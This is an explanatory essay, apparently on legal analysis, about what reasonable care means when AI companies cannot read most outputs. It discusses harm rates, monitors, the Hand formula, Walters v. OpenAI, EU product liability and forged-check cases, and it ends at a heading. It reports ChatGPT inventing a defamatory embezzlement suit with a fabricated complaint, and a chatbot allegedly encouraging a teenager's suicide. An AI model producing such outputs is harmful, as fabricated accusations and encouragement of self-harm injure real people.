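# Reasonable care when no human can review most AI outputs

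## Why most outputs go unread, and what negligence law asks

Negligence law requires reasonable care, meaning the precautions a reasonable person or firm would take against foreseeable harm. Courts developed this standard in cases about drivers, doctors and shipowners, whose conduct a jury could examine one act at a time. Large AI systems produce billions of outputs a day (an output is one response or action), and staff at the companies that run them read almost none. The user who asked for an answer usually reads it, but that user may be the person least able to see what is wrong with it, or may want to use it to do harm. When the system acts on its own, such as by sending an email or changing a file, it may be that no one reads the output.

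### The arithmetic of volume

OpenAI told Axios in July 2025, and confirmed to The Verge, that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day, about 330 million of them from the United States, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. If each prompt produces one output and each output takes a minute to read, one person can read 480 in an eight-hour day. Reading all 2.5 billion would take about 5.2 million people working every day, or 7.3 million working five days a week. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the reading would cost over $800 million a day.

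That count is old and almost certainly low by now. In 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion active users, 200 million of them added in two months. It also claimed that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five on Google, but did not explain the comparison, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Google handled just under 14 billion searches a day, according to the TechCrunch report behind beSpacific's *ChatGPT users send 2.5 billion prompts a day*. A fifth of that is about 2.8 billion, not counting requests for code, essays or advice that do not resemble a search. People also use the service more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, an analysis from June 2026, found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

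Chat is only part of the traffic, because other companies' software also sends requests directly to the models through an interface called an API. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, put Google's API traffic at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, up 40% in three months. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Someone reading 240 words a minute reads about 320 tokens, so keeping pace would take 100 million people reading at any moment. The 32 billion probably includes text that customers send in as well as text the models write, but even if only a tenth were output, reading it would still take 10 million people at any moment.

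A large company can afford to have people read a small share of its outputs. Reading one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion outputs takes about 5,200 people, and reading one in ten thousand takes about 520. A firm can therefore keep individual review, in which a person examines one output and can change or stop what follows from it, for a few kinds of output. It can run a sampled audit, which closely examines a random share of outputs to estimate how often something goes wrong in all of them. Or it can use a monitor, an automated classifier that scores every output or exchange for signs of harm and raises a flag when an item may be harmful and needs a further step.

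### Rare harms and how to count them

Most unread outputs are harmless, but even a very low rate of harm adds up over enough queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that an operator with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a harmful output, should expect about one harmful output a day. At 2.5 billion queries a day, the same rate gives about 2,500.

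Testing before release does not remove these cases, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Angell and colleagues gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, none disguised to get round the models' safety training, and had an automated judge score the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These rates may not hold for the large commercial services, which run different models behind further safeguards. But one harmless answer in a test is weak evidence that thousands more answers to the same request will all be harmless.

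Four measures describe how well a check handles this kind of harm. The counts below are invented figures for a monitor that screens 100,000 outputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful, here 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the monitor catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Human reviewers also have a recall, since a person can read a harmful output and miss the harm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the monitor wrongly flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, here 90 of 1,089, or about 8%.

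Accuracy is nearly useless as evidence of care. A vendor could truthfully call this monitor 99% accurate, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor, so it falls as harm gets rarer. This base-rate problem affects all monitors of rare events. The firm can examine the 1,089 flagged items, but it learns of the ten harmful outputs the monitor missed only if somebody looks among the 98,911 it passed, or if a victim complains.

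### The elements of negligence

Negligence is part of tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. In the United States it is mostly state law made by judges, so the details vary by state. The claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and show that the claim is more likely true than not.

Duty is rarely an obstacle to a negligence claim. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, and that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. However, Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects that some courts may find no duty to distant victims whom nobody could have had in mind when the developer released a free service to the public.

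A defendant breaches the duty by falling short of reasonable care. The standard is objective, so the law expects the same care on the road from a racing driver and a newly licensed teenager. On Choi's account, an AI developer could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but would not have to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice. Custom, meaning what firms in a trade usually do, is evidence of reasonable care but not proof. Courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but a firm that follows them can still lose if the whole industry lags behind. Doctors and lawyers are an exception, since courts judge them by the customs of their profession, and Choi thinks this gentler rule may suit AI better while methods are still changing fast. The choice matters for unread outputs because, if hardly any AI company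 audited its traffic, a customary standard would excuse those that did not, while the ordinary standard might not.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness, and that it was not too remote or unforeseeable a result of it. The "but for" test is awkward to apply when a precaution works only some of the time. Suppose a firm ran no monitor, and the best one available has 40% recall for the kind of output that hurt the claimant. More likely than not, that monitor would have missed this output too. Applied strictly, the test defeats the claim, although the monitor would have prevented four such injuries in ten. If the monitor had 90% recall, the claim would pass the test. A claim based on a missing audit is even harder to prove. An audit of one output in a thousand would almost certainly have skipped the harmful one, so the claimant would have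 to prove that the audit would have revealed a pattern early enough for the firm to fix it.

Scholars disagree about how far the foreseeability requirement limits negligence claims over AI errors. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that these errors are often unforeseeable in practice because the tools find patterns that people cannot check, so injuries become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology" rather than anyone's fault. Choi holds that a developer need only have been able to foresee the general nature of the harm, not exactly how the injury would happen. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Selbst is writing about someone using a tool on an individual case. A company with access to all the traffic knows, or can find out, roughly how many outputs in a million go wrong, though it cannot foresee which ones. It therefore matters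 whether a court judges the single bad output or the process behind it, an issue in the Georgia defamation suit Walters v. OpenAI.

The last element, damage, means an injury that the law recognises, typically bodily harm or damage to property. Claims for purely economic loss or for emotional distress alone often fail. Risky conduct that causes no injury does not create liability in negligence. A driver who runs a red light and hits no one may get a ticket but owes no compensation. Similarly, a firm that examines none of its outputs is not liable in negligence until one of them causes such an injury.

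### When a precaution is due

The best-known test for breach comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 a barge carrying flour came loose from a pier while the employee who should have been watching it was ashore, and it drifted off and sank. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard. Judge Learned Hand made the answer depend on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Under the Hand formula, a precaution is due when

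B < P × L.

The precaution in dispute was a human watcher. Hand required the owner to have someone aboard during daylight working hours, but not around the clock.

To apply the formula to AI outputs, again with invented figures, suppose that one output in a million injures someone and that the average loss is $50,000. A million outputs then carry an expected loss of $50,000. Having people read all of them, at a minute each and $20 an hour, would cost about $333,000, so the firm need not do it, even if the readers would catch every harmful output. A monitor that catches 60% of harmful outputs would prevent $30,000 of expected loss. If it costs $2,000 per million outputs, including the handling of its flags, reasonable care requires it. That leaves $20,000 of expected loss, and any further measure is required only if it costs less than the share of that loss it would prevent.

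The result depends on the stakes. If the outputs are drug doses, one in 10,000 injures a patient, and the average loss is the same, the expected loss from a million outputs is $5 million. Reasonable care then requires individual review, which costs $333,000, provided the reviewers catch more than about 7% of the errors. So volume alone does not excuse a firm from reading its outputs.

In actual cases, juries ordinarily decide what was reasonable, and they do so without calculating it. The burden B includes things without a price, such as the delay while an answer waits for a reader and the loss of privacy when strangers read users' conversations. P may be the hardest of the three to estimate. Choi points to the AI Risk Management Framework, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods".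 A firm that has never measured its rate of harm has no value for P, and the failure to measure may itself be careless.

Negligence law makes a defendant pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, while strict liability makes it pay for harm it caused however careful it was. One form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing the most capable AI models could conceivably qualify, but they note that courts are reluctant to add new activities to this category.

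### Who owes the care

Several parties may owe a duty of care for the same output. The developer builds and trains the model. The deployer, often the same company, offers it to users in a product or service. A professional user, such as a doctor or a financial adviser, relies on the output when serving someone else. Selbst stresses that these users keep their own duty, so a doctor must understand a tool well enough to use it with care and is liable for malpractice if she does not.

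Many harmful outputs injure nobody until a user acts on them, and the law on when developers and deployers are liable for those injuries is unsettled. Courts tend not to hold a defendant liable when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that AI companies will find it hard to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, since many have publicly acknowledged that serious misuse is possible. They add that some courts have nevertheless shielded gun manufacturers from liability for entirely foreseeable misuse, and that states may split over AI in the same way.

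Volume is a much bigger problem for developers and deployers than for professional users. A doctor who consults a model thirty times a day can read every answer. The companies that run the model cannot read billions of outputs, but they can screen the traffic, sample it, and change the system when a pattern of harm appears. The question in negligence law is then which substitutes for individual review a careful firm must adopt, and how good they must be.

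## Judging the single output or the process that produced it

When an AI output injures someone, a court can judge the output, by asking whether a careful person would have written it, or the process that let it through, by asking whether the company took the precautions a careful company would have taken against outputs of that kind. The answers can differ, because a company with excellent testing and monitoring will still produce a few terrible outputs if it produces enough outputs, and a company with neither may go for months without hurting anyone.

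Some legislators want courts to judge the output. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill, S0358, pending in June 2025, that would make developers liable for injuries to non-users whenever the system's conduct would count as negligent or intentional in a human. A developer could be liable even after taking considerable care. By contrast, the claimant in an ordinary negligence suit has to show that the company was careless, because the law places no duty of care on software itself.

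### The argument from impossibility

Few lawyers would dispute that nobody is negligent for failing to do the impossible. The argument for judging the process applies this principle to companies that serve billions of outputs and cannot have people read them all. On this view, leaving an output unread is not careless in itself, and a court has to judge the company by what it did instead.

The second premise is not literally true, because a company could hire millions of readers, though at absurd expense. Under the Hand formula, the company is excused from doing so because the burden of reading everything far exceeds the harm it would prevent. Delay is part of that burden. Christopher Jules White, OpenAI's expert witness in Walters v. OpenAI, reported that any attempt to vet a language model's answers in real time would undercut one of its main benefits, producing new text in seconds. That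 is a good point about chat, but a weaker one about an AI agent's large bank transfer, which can usually wait a minute for somebody to look at it.

The company could not have read all its outputs, but it could have read any one of them, including the one that hurt the claimant. To justify skipping that one, it needs a defensible way of choosing which outputs people read and how to screen the rest. It makes that choice in advance, for all its outputs at once, and the choice is what a court can fairly judge.

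So the argument protects companies less than it may seem to. Under it, a claimant can't win merely by showing that nobody read the output. But it doesn't protect a company that had no method, or one that didn't read a small class of dangerous outputs, such as drug doses, that a careful company would have checked one by one. The single output also still matters as evidence of causation.

### Walters v. OpenAI

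A Georgia trial court decided Walters v. OpenAI in May 2025. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), a think-tank commentary, describes it as the first suit against an AI developer by someone who said that a "hallucinated", or invented, output had defamed him.

The output concerned Mark Walters, the host of two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, a journalist on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) sets out what followed. Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only a web address. It replied that it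 had no internet access and could not read documents. When he entered the address again, ChatGPT described a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When he asked once more, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, who had never been the foundation's treasurer. ChatGPT also supplied the full text of a complaint in Gottlieb v. Walters, a case that does not exist (Walters, 2025, *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*).

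Riehl looked up the case number and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. He then called the foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb, who told him the story was made up. This took about an hour and a half, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. Riehl never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts, word for word, and ChatGPT did not repeat the mistake, so a test with those prompts before release might well have missed it too.

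The court refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024 and gave no explanation, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes. After the parties exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her order at length. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

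One ground was that the output was not defamatory. A statement defames someone only if a reasonable reader could take it as describing actual facts. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and he knew from experience that it sometimes invented things. ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped in September 2021. The judge also found that Riehl had not believed the output. Walters had disputed this, quoting Riehl's testimony that the output was "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point".

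The court also ruled against Walters because he had no recoverable damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual harm. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction. The law presumes damages for some kinds of accusation, but because this one touched a matter of public concern, he would have had to prove "actual malice" to receive them.

The remaining ground was fault. A private person suing for defamation in Georgia must prove at least negligence. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Judge Cason held that Walters was a public figure and that he had proved neither negligence nor actual malice.

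These two standards of fault depend on different facts. Actual malice concerns what somebody knew about the particular statement, and AEI quotes the judge's finding that no evidence showed anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false. In the part of its brief on actual malice, OpenAI called human review of all outputs "not even feasible" to show that nobody at the company had known of the statement. Walters replied that on this reasoning OpenAI could "unleash this machine on the public with impunity because no person is involved". He had a point, because if liability depends on what an employee knew about one output, a company that reads no outputs is almost completely safe.

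On negligence, by contrast, the judge looked at the process. She wrote that Walters had no evidence of "what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have employed". Georgia courts measure a publisher's care against the skill and experience of its profession, which claimants normally prove through an expert, but Walters had none. OpenAI's expert, White, reported that the company trained its models on enormous amounts of data and then adjusted them with human feedback to reduce such errors. He added that every major language model makes mistakes of this kind. Walters did not rebut him. On negligence, Walters argued in his brief only that the question was for the jury and that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although OpenAI had denied it in a section of its own brief.

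Walters's remaining argument was that OpenAI knew ChatGPT invented facts and released it anyway. At the hearing, his lawyer argued that a prudent person would not "unleash a system on the public" if it invented falsehoods about people, ABA Journal reports. Judge Cason answered that this would be strict liability, because a developer could not run a language model at all without being liable for every mistaken output, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors".

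The warnings helped OpenAI because the judge treated them both as a reason not to read the output as a statement of fact and as a precaution. OpenAI's terms of use advised users to check accuracy, "including by using human review of the Output", so the company passed to its users the individual review that it said it could not do itself. That can work when the user is a sceptical journalist who has the real complaint. But Walters was not the user, and his protection depended entirely on Riehl's diligence.

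Walters's brief contained no evidence of how often ChatGPT invented accusations against real people, or of a precaution that would have prevented this one at a reasonable cost. He did point out that an OpenAI witness would not say whether the company, after learning of the accusation, had done anything to stop ChatGPT from repeating it. That could have started a case about the process, but he used it to argue actual malice.

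### How far the ruling reaches

A state trial court's decision does not bind other courts, even in Georgia, though other judges may find it persuasive. Since Walters would have lost on damages alone, a later court can also treat the reasoning about negligence as unnecessary to the result. The case also concerns defamation, where the constitutional protection of speech favours defendants. Someone physically injured by a chatbot's advice would not have to prove actual malice, and could argue that the AI industry's customs are evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive.

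Goldman, a law professor, thinks the suit was so weak that it teaches little. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, because the leading company more or less sets that standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller developers may not be able to afford to. AEI welcomed the decision for encouraging developers to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what they are told. The incentive to reduce errors will be weak, though, if courts simply accept a developer's own expert. Walters did not challenge White's account of OpenAI's efforts, so no one tested it.

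The lawyer Nataly Tedone, writing on the media-law blog Inforrm a year after the decision, doubts that disclaimers will matter as much as people come to trust AI more. She expects the harder cases to involve users who rely on a false output or spread it widely. A more accurate system may be more dangerous to the few people it makes false statements about, since users will have less reason to check.

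### Whether the scale was itself a choice

A better version of Walters's argument about release is that OpenAI cannot read billions of outputs because it chose to offer a service that produces billions of them. It could have admitted fewer users, refused some kinds of request or waited until the system was more reliable. A nursery that takes in two hundred children with two staff cannot defend itself by saying that two people cannot watch that many.

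The law professor Gabriel Weil believes that negligence law cannot deal with this objection, and that AI developers should therefore face strict liability. Ramakrishnan (2026) sets out and disputes his reasoning in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. On Weil's view, courts in negligence cases examine how carefully someone did something, not whether they should have done it at all. Some AI failures come from behaviour that nobody can yet predict or prevent, so there is no precaution the developer should have taken and the claim fails. In the standard example, a trucker who takes a much longer route because it is prettier puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call that choice negligent if the trucker drove carefully.

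Ramakrishnan replies that deciding to release a model despite a large remaining risk is itself a failure to take care in developing and releasing models. Courts have sometimes found fault with doing an activity at all. In Bolton v. Stone (1951), an English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if cricket on a ground creates a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". In Lance v. Wyeth (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan thinks judges do not fault the trucker because society accepts that sort of driving, but that society has not accepted the release of dangerous AI systems.

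He also found no case in which an AI developer sued over its model's dangerous behaviour had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. For example, in the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged him, OpenAI said that it had tested the model thoroughly and built safeguards into it.

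Ramakrishnan's view is compatible with Judge Cason's ruling. As she held, treating every release with a known error rate as careless amounts to strict liability. But a claimant can argue within ordinary negligence law that a particular release, at its size and with its safeguards, created more risk than its benefits justified. That argument requires evidence, which Walters did not offer, of how often the system goes wrong, how much harm results, and what a smaller or later release would have prevented.

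If ChatGPT had a tenth of its traffic, it would make roughly a tenth of the mistakes and do roughly a tenth of the good, so scale alone does not justify the objection. The objection is strong only where a smaller service would also be safer per output, either because people could then check the dangerous answers or because a slow launch would expose a fault before it reached millions of users. The nursery meets this condition because each child is safer when there are fewer children.

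### The Hand formula for a billion outputs

A company decides on its precautions once, for all its outputs, so a court should apply the Hand formula to all of them together. Suppose that a service produces a billion outputs a year, that one in 100 million injures someone, and that the average loss per injury is $1 million. The expected loss is only one cent per output, but over the year it adds up to $10 million from ten injuries.

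Suppose also that the average output is worth five cents, after costs, to the user and the company combined, and that 1% of outputs, all answers to one kind of request, cause half the injuries. The company could then consider four precautions, each shown here on its own.

| Precaution | Yearly burden | Expected loss prevented | Due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have people read every output | $333 million | At most $10 million | No |
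| Withdraw the service | $50 million in lost value | $10 million | No |
| Retrain the model, halving the injuries | $3 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Refuse the riskiest kind of request | $0.5 million in lost value | $5 million | Yes |

The value of retraining has to be judged across all outputs. Retraining costs the company $3 million a year and removes half a cent of expected loss from each output, so it is worth doing for any service with more than 600 million outputs a year. Reading an output costs 33 cents regardless of volume, so it is never worthwhile against a risk of one cent. A high-volume company is therefore excused from reading its outputs but must pay for improvements that a small competitor need not make.

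A court could accept the "scale was chosen" objection if it required the company only to refuse the riskiest requests. Withdrawing the whole service would cost five times the harm it prevented, but refusing the riskiest 1% of requests would prevent ten times as much harm as it cost. Reasonable care would then no longer require the $3 million retraining, because it would prevent only half of the remaining $5 million in expected loss.

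### Who bears the harm that gets through

If the company takes either precaution, about five people a year will still suffer injuries, with combined losses of $5 million. The company will have taken reasonable care, so it will owe them nothing in negligence. They will bear the losses themselves unless they have insurance or can sue someone else. The main alternatives to a pure process standard would treat these people differently.

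The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has made the best-known case for judging high-volume decisions as a system, in her work on how online platforms moderate users' posts. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) traced a shift from treating each post as a matter of individual right to balancing interests across the whole system. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2023) criticises regulators for picturing moderation as a kind of court that rules on one post after another, which leads them to think that user appeals are the best way to hold platforms accountable. She considers "individual error correction" inadequate and wants lawmakers to concentrate on the decisions platforms make before any individual case arises.

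The argument applies well to what a regulator of AI companies should inspect. It does little for the five injured people, because a better system protects only those who come after them. That may be acceptable when the loss is a wrongly deleted post, but much less so when someone has hospital bills. Judging the process also risks companies producing paperwork instead of safety, which AI Frontiers calls "accountability theatre".

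Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the standard but make it easier to prove. Under his malfunction doctrine, a claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury and win without any other evidence that the developer was careless. He models this on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets juries infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens only through carelessness. He offers two definitions of a malfunction: behaviour that would be seriously unlawful and harmful in a human, such as a crime or an intentional tort, and behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. Encouraging a user to commit suicide would count under either. His main reason for the doctrine is that developers have nearly all the expertise. Many outside specialists used to work for them or depend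 on them for access to their models, so claimants may struggle to find an expert witness.

If inventing an embezzlement suit counts as a malfunction, the doctrine would supply what Walters's negligence claim lacked, though he would still have lost on the other grounds. The five injured people would get a hearing, and probably better settlement offers. But they would still get nothing if the developer persuaded the jury that it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer loses unless it proves it was careful.

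High volume weakens the inference, however. In the example, a company that retrained its model would expect five injuries a year, and one that took no precautions would expect ten. Both would almost certainly injure somebody, so a single injury is weak evidence of which kind of company caused it. Ramakrishnan would reply that a glaring malfunction suggests the developer either missed a dangerous tendency it should have found or knew of the tendency and released the model anyway. That is convincing when the model misbehaves repeatedly in similar conversations, but less so for a mistake like the one about Walters, which nobody managed to reproduce.

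Strict liability would compensate all five victims, and they would not have to prove what went on inside the company. The company would pay $5 million a year, or half a cent per output, and could add that to its prices. It would still take the precautions that save more than they cost, because it would otherwise have to pay for the injuries they prevent. It would also have a reason to drop any kind of output that did more harm than it was worth, which would answer the objection about scale without requiring a court to decide how large a service should be.

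Ramakrishnan has two main objections to strict liability. The first is that a developer that pays for all the harm from its AI but collects only part of the benefit may hold back outputs that are worth having. The second concerns disasters too big for the developer to pay for. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release might save it from liability altogether. This is a serious argument about catastrophes, but a weak one against strict liability for scattered injuries that a large company can easily pay for.

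The European Union has chosen a form of strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and treats software as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not damage to reputation, so it would not have helped Walters.

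The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that a claimant need not show that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. One harmful output in 100 million does not obviously make a product defective. The directive therefore requires courts to presume a defect in three situations, which Mondaq's *Defective by Design* lists: the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction in normal use causes the damage. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

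The last presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's doctrine, but under the directive the company has to show that the product was not defective, and showing that it was careful is not enough. If a chatbot had urged a child to commit suicide, the family could probably rely on the presumption, even against a company with an excellent process. Someone who took the wrong dose of a medicine because of a plausible but mistaken answer would have a harder time, because the company could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect answers from a product that carries a warning about mistakes. Courts have yet to decide whether that is a good defence.

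## When leaving items unread counts as ordinary care: forged bank checks

Clerks at American banks used to compare the signature on each check with a card the customer had signed. Around 1980, as volumes grew, many banks let computers pay the smaller checks automatically, without anyone looking at the signatures. Customers who lost money to forgers then sued, arguing that a bank that doesn't look at a signature has taken no care at all. These cases are the closest precedent for unread AI outputs, because the banks could have read any particular check but decided in advance to leave most unread.

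### Who pays for a forged check

A bank that pays a forged check normally bears the loss, even if it was careful, because it may take money from an account only with the customer's authority, and a forged signature doesn't provide that. Judge Kaye (1989) described this as strict liability in *Putnam Rolling Ladder Co. v. Manufacturers Hanover Trust Co.*, a decision of New York's highest court.

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that states enact with variations, shifts some of the loss to careless customers. Customers must promptly examine each statement the bank makes available, and those who don't generally cannot recover for later forgeries by the same person. In the 1980s this bar took effect no more than 14 days after the first statement showing a forgery. It did not apply if the customer proved that the bank had paid the checks without "ordinary care", a term the drafters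 used in its normal tort sense of reasonable care. The bank then bore the whole loss, even if the customer had been far more careless.

The lawsuits over unread checks were therefore about losses that the customer could have prevented by reading its bank statements. In most of them, a bookkeeper who handled the statements had forged the employer's signature for months.

### A bank with no procedure

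The first leading case is *Medford Irrigation District v. Western Bank*, decided by the Oregon Court of Appeals in 1984. The district's bookkeeper forged its manager's name on several checks in the autumn of 1980. Western Bank's computer paid all checks under $5,000 unless there was a hold or a stop-payment order, and set larger ones aside for someone to examine. The bank had calculated that examining signatures cost about $200,000 a year and caught few forgeries, and it said most American banks of its size used the same method. The district conceded that it had been negligent too, because it had neither supervised the bookkeeper nor reviewed its bank statements.

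The court ruled for the district without a trial, holding that, as a matter of law, Western had failed to exercise ordinary care. Any procedure might have been enough, even one that didn't involve looking at signatures, so long as it would "reasonably relate to the detection of unauthorized signatures", but Western had none for checks under $5,000. The court accepted that having no procedure might be a prudent business decision, but held that neither the savings nor the practice of other banks made it ordinary care.

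The court never compared the $200,000 with the losses that examination would have prevented, which weakens its opinion. Under the Hand formula, a bank is not careless for omitting a precaution that costs more than it saves. The court relied instead on the bank's implied promise to pay only on an authorised signature. AI companies do not usually promise that every output will be sound, so this part of the reasoning is hard to apply to them.

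The court also refused to consider whether care would have made a difference. A bank officer had sworn that the forgeries were too good for anyone to spot. In an ordinary negligence suit, that testimony could have defeated the claim for lack of causation. But the court read the Code to make a negligent bank liable for the full amount of the checks regardless.

### A bank that examined a random 1%

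Four years later a bank that left most of its smaller checks unread won its case. Breyer (1988), in *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corporation*, wrote the opinion as a federal appeals judge, before he joined the Supreme Court. An employee of Zapata had stolen blank checks and forged them, mostly for $150 to $800 each. The bank paid out $109,247 before Zapata looked closely at its statements. The bank's staff examined the signatures on

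- all checks for more than $1,000,
- checks between $100 and $1,000 that gave some reason for suspicion, such as a customer's warning or an account without enough money in it, and
- a random 1% of the other checks between $100 and $1,000.

The bank examined every check by hand until 1981, and changing its method saved it about $125,000 a year. Under the old system it had lost $10,000 to $15,000 a year to forgeries, and it predicted from its own study that the loss would stay the same. An industry expert agreed that the new method let through no more forgeries. Breyer concluded that an industry-wide practice that saves money without a significant rise in undetected forgeries shows at least ordinary care. Even if losses rose, Zapata had to show that the rise was unreasonable given the savings, and it had no evidence of that. Breyer rejected Zapata's argument that the savings were irrelevant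 and that the bank had taken "no care" over the checks it did not examine, because Zapata was assuming what it had to prove.

The bank's evidence was weaker than the result suggests, because nobody challenged it. The forgeries on Zapata's account alone came to more than seven times the top of the bank's range for annual losses. The range therefore probably left out losses that the bank could pass to its customers. A court deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost should count everyone's losses, including those of customers who failed to read their statements.

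A 1% random sample has a 99% chance of missing a single forged check, but it works much better against repeated forgery. If Zapata's forged checks averaged $475, there were about 230 of them, and the sample had about a 90% chance of including at least one. The bank nevertheless kept paying until Zapata complained, so either the sample missed them all or somebody looked at a forged signature and let it pass. Western Bank didn't examine any checks under $5,000 unless the customer had asked it to, a practice Breyer thought "more obviously unreasonable".

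### The Illinois judges disagree

Wilder Binding, an Illinois company, hired a bookkeeper in December 1983. Over about six months she forged 42 checks, each for less than $1,000, and took $25,255. The company's bank, Oak Park Trust and Savings, handled 8,000 to 11,000 checks a day. It employed five full-time staff and some part-timers to verify the signatures on the 650 to 750 checks for more than $1,000, and its machines paid the rest automatically. The bank refunded the forgeries on the last two statements as a favour to an old customer, and Wilder sued for the remaining $19,630.

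Wilder won at first. Linn (1988), in *Wilder Binding Co. v. Oak Park Trust & Savings Bank*, followed the Oregon decision and said banks could examine every check, inspect some at random, or pay small checks automatically and absorb the cost of the forgeries that got through. The last option would let a company leave everything unread as long as it paid for the consequences. In dissent, Presiding Justice Jiganti objected that this amounted to strict liability and ignored how many checks a bank has to process cheaply.

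The state's supreme court reversed the decision. Chief Justice Moran (1990) held in *Wilder Binding v. Oak Park Trust & Savings Bank* that a jury, or a judge sitting without one, should decide whether the bank had used ordinary care. The bank had sworn evidence that at least four other Chicago-area banks sorted checks the same way, and that was enough to require a trial. The majority did not decide whether the practice was careful.

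Justice Calvo, joined by one colleague, would have ruled for Wilder. He calculated that the bank excluded about 93% of its checks from review because of their amount alone. He thought every check should be "subject to some probability of examination", though he didn't ask the bank to read them all. He mentioned the Rhode Island bank's system as an example, without endorsing its 1% rate. A 1% sample would have had about a one-in-three chance of including at least one of the bookkeeper's 42 checks.

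The bank also argued that sending customers their statements was a procedure for finding forgeries. Calvo answered that customers already had a duty to read their statements, and that the bank could not use their duty to meet its own. The same objection applies to an AI company whose main precaution is warning users to check the output.

### A bank that read every check and lost

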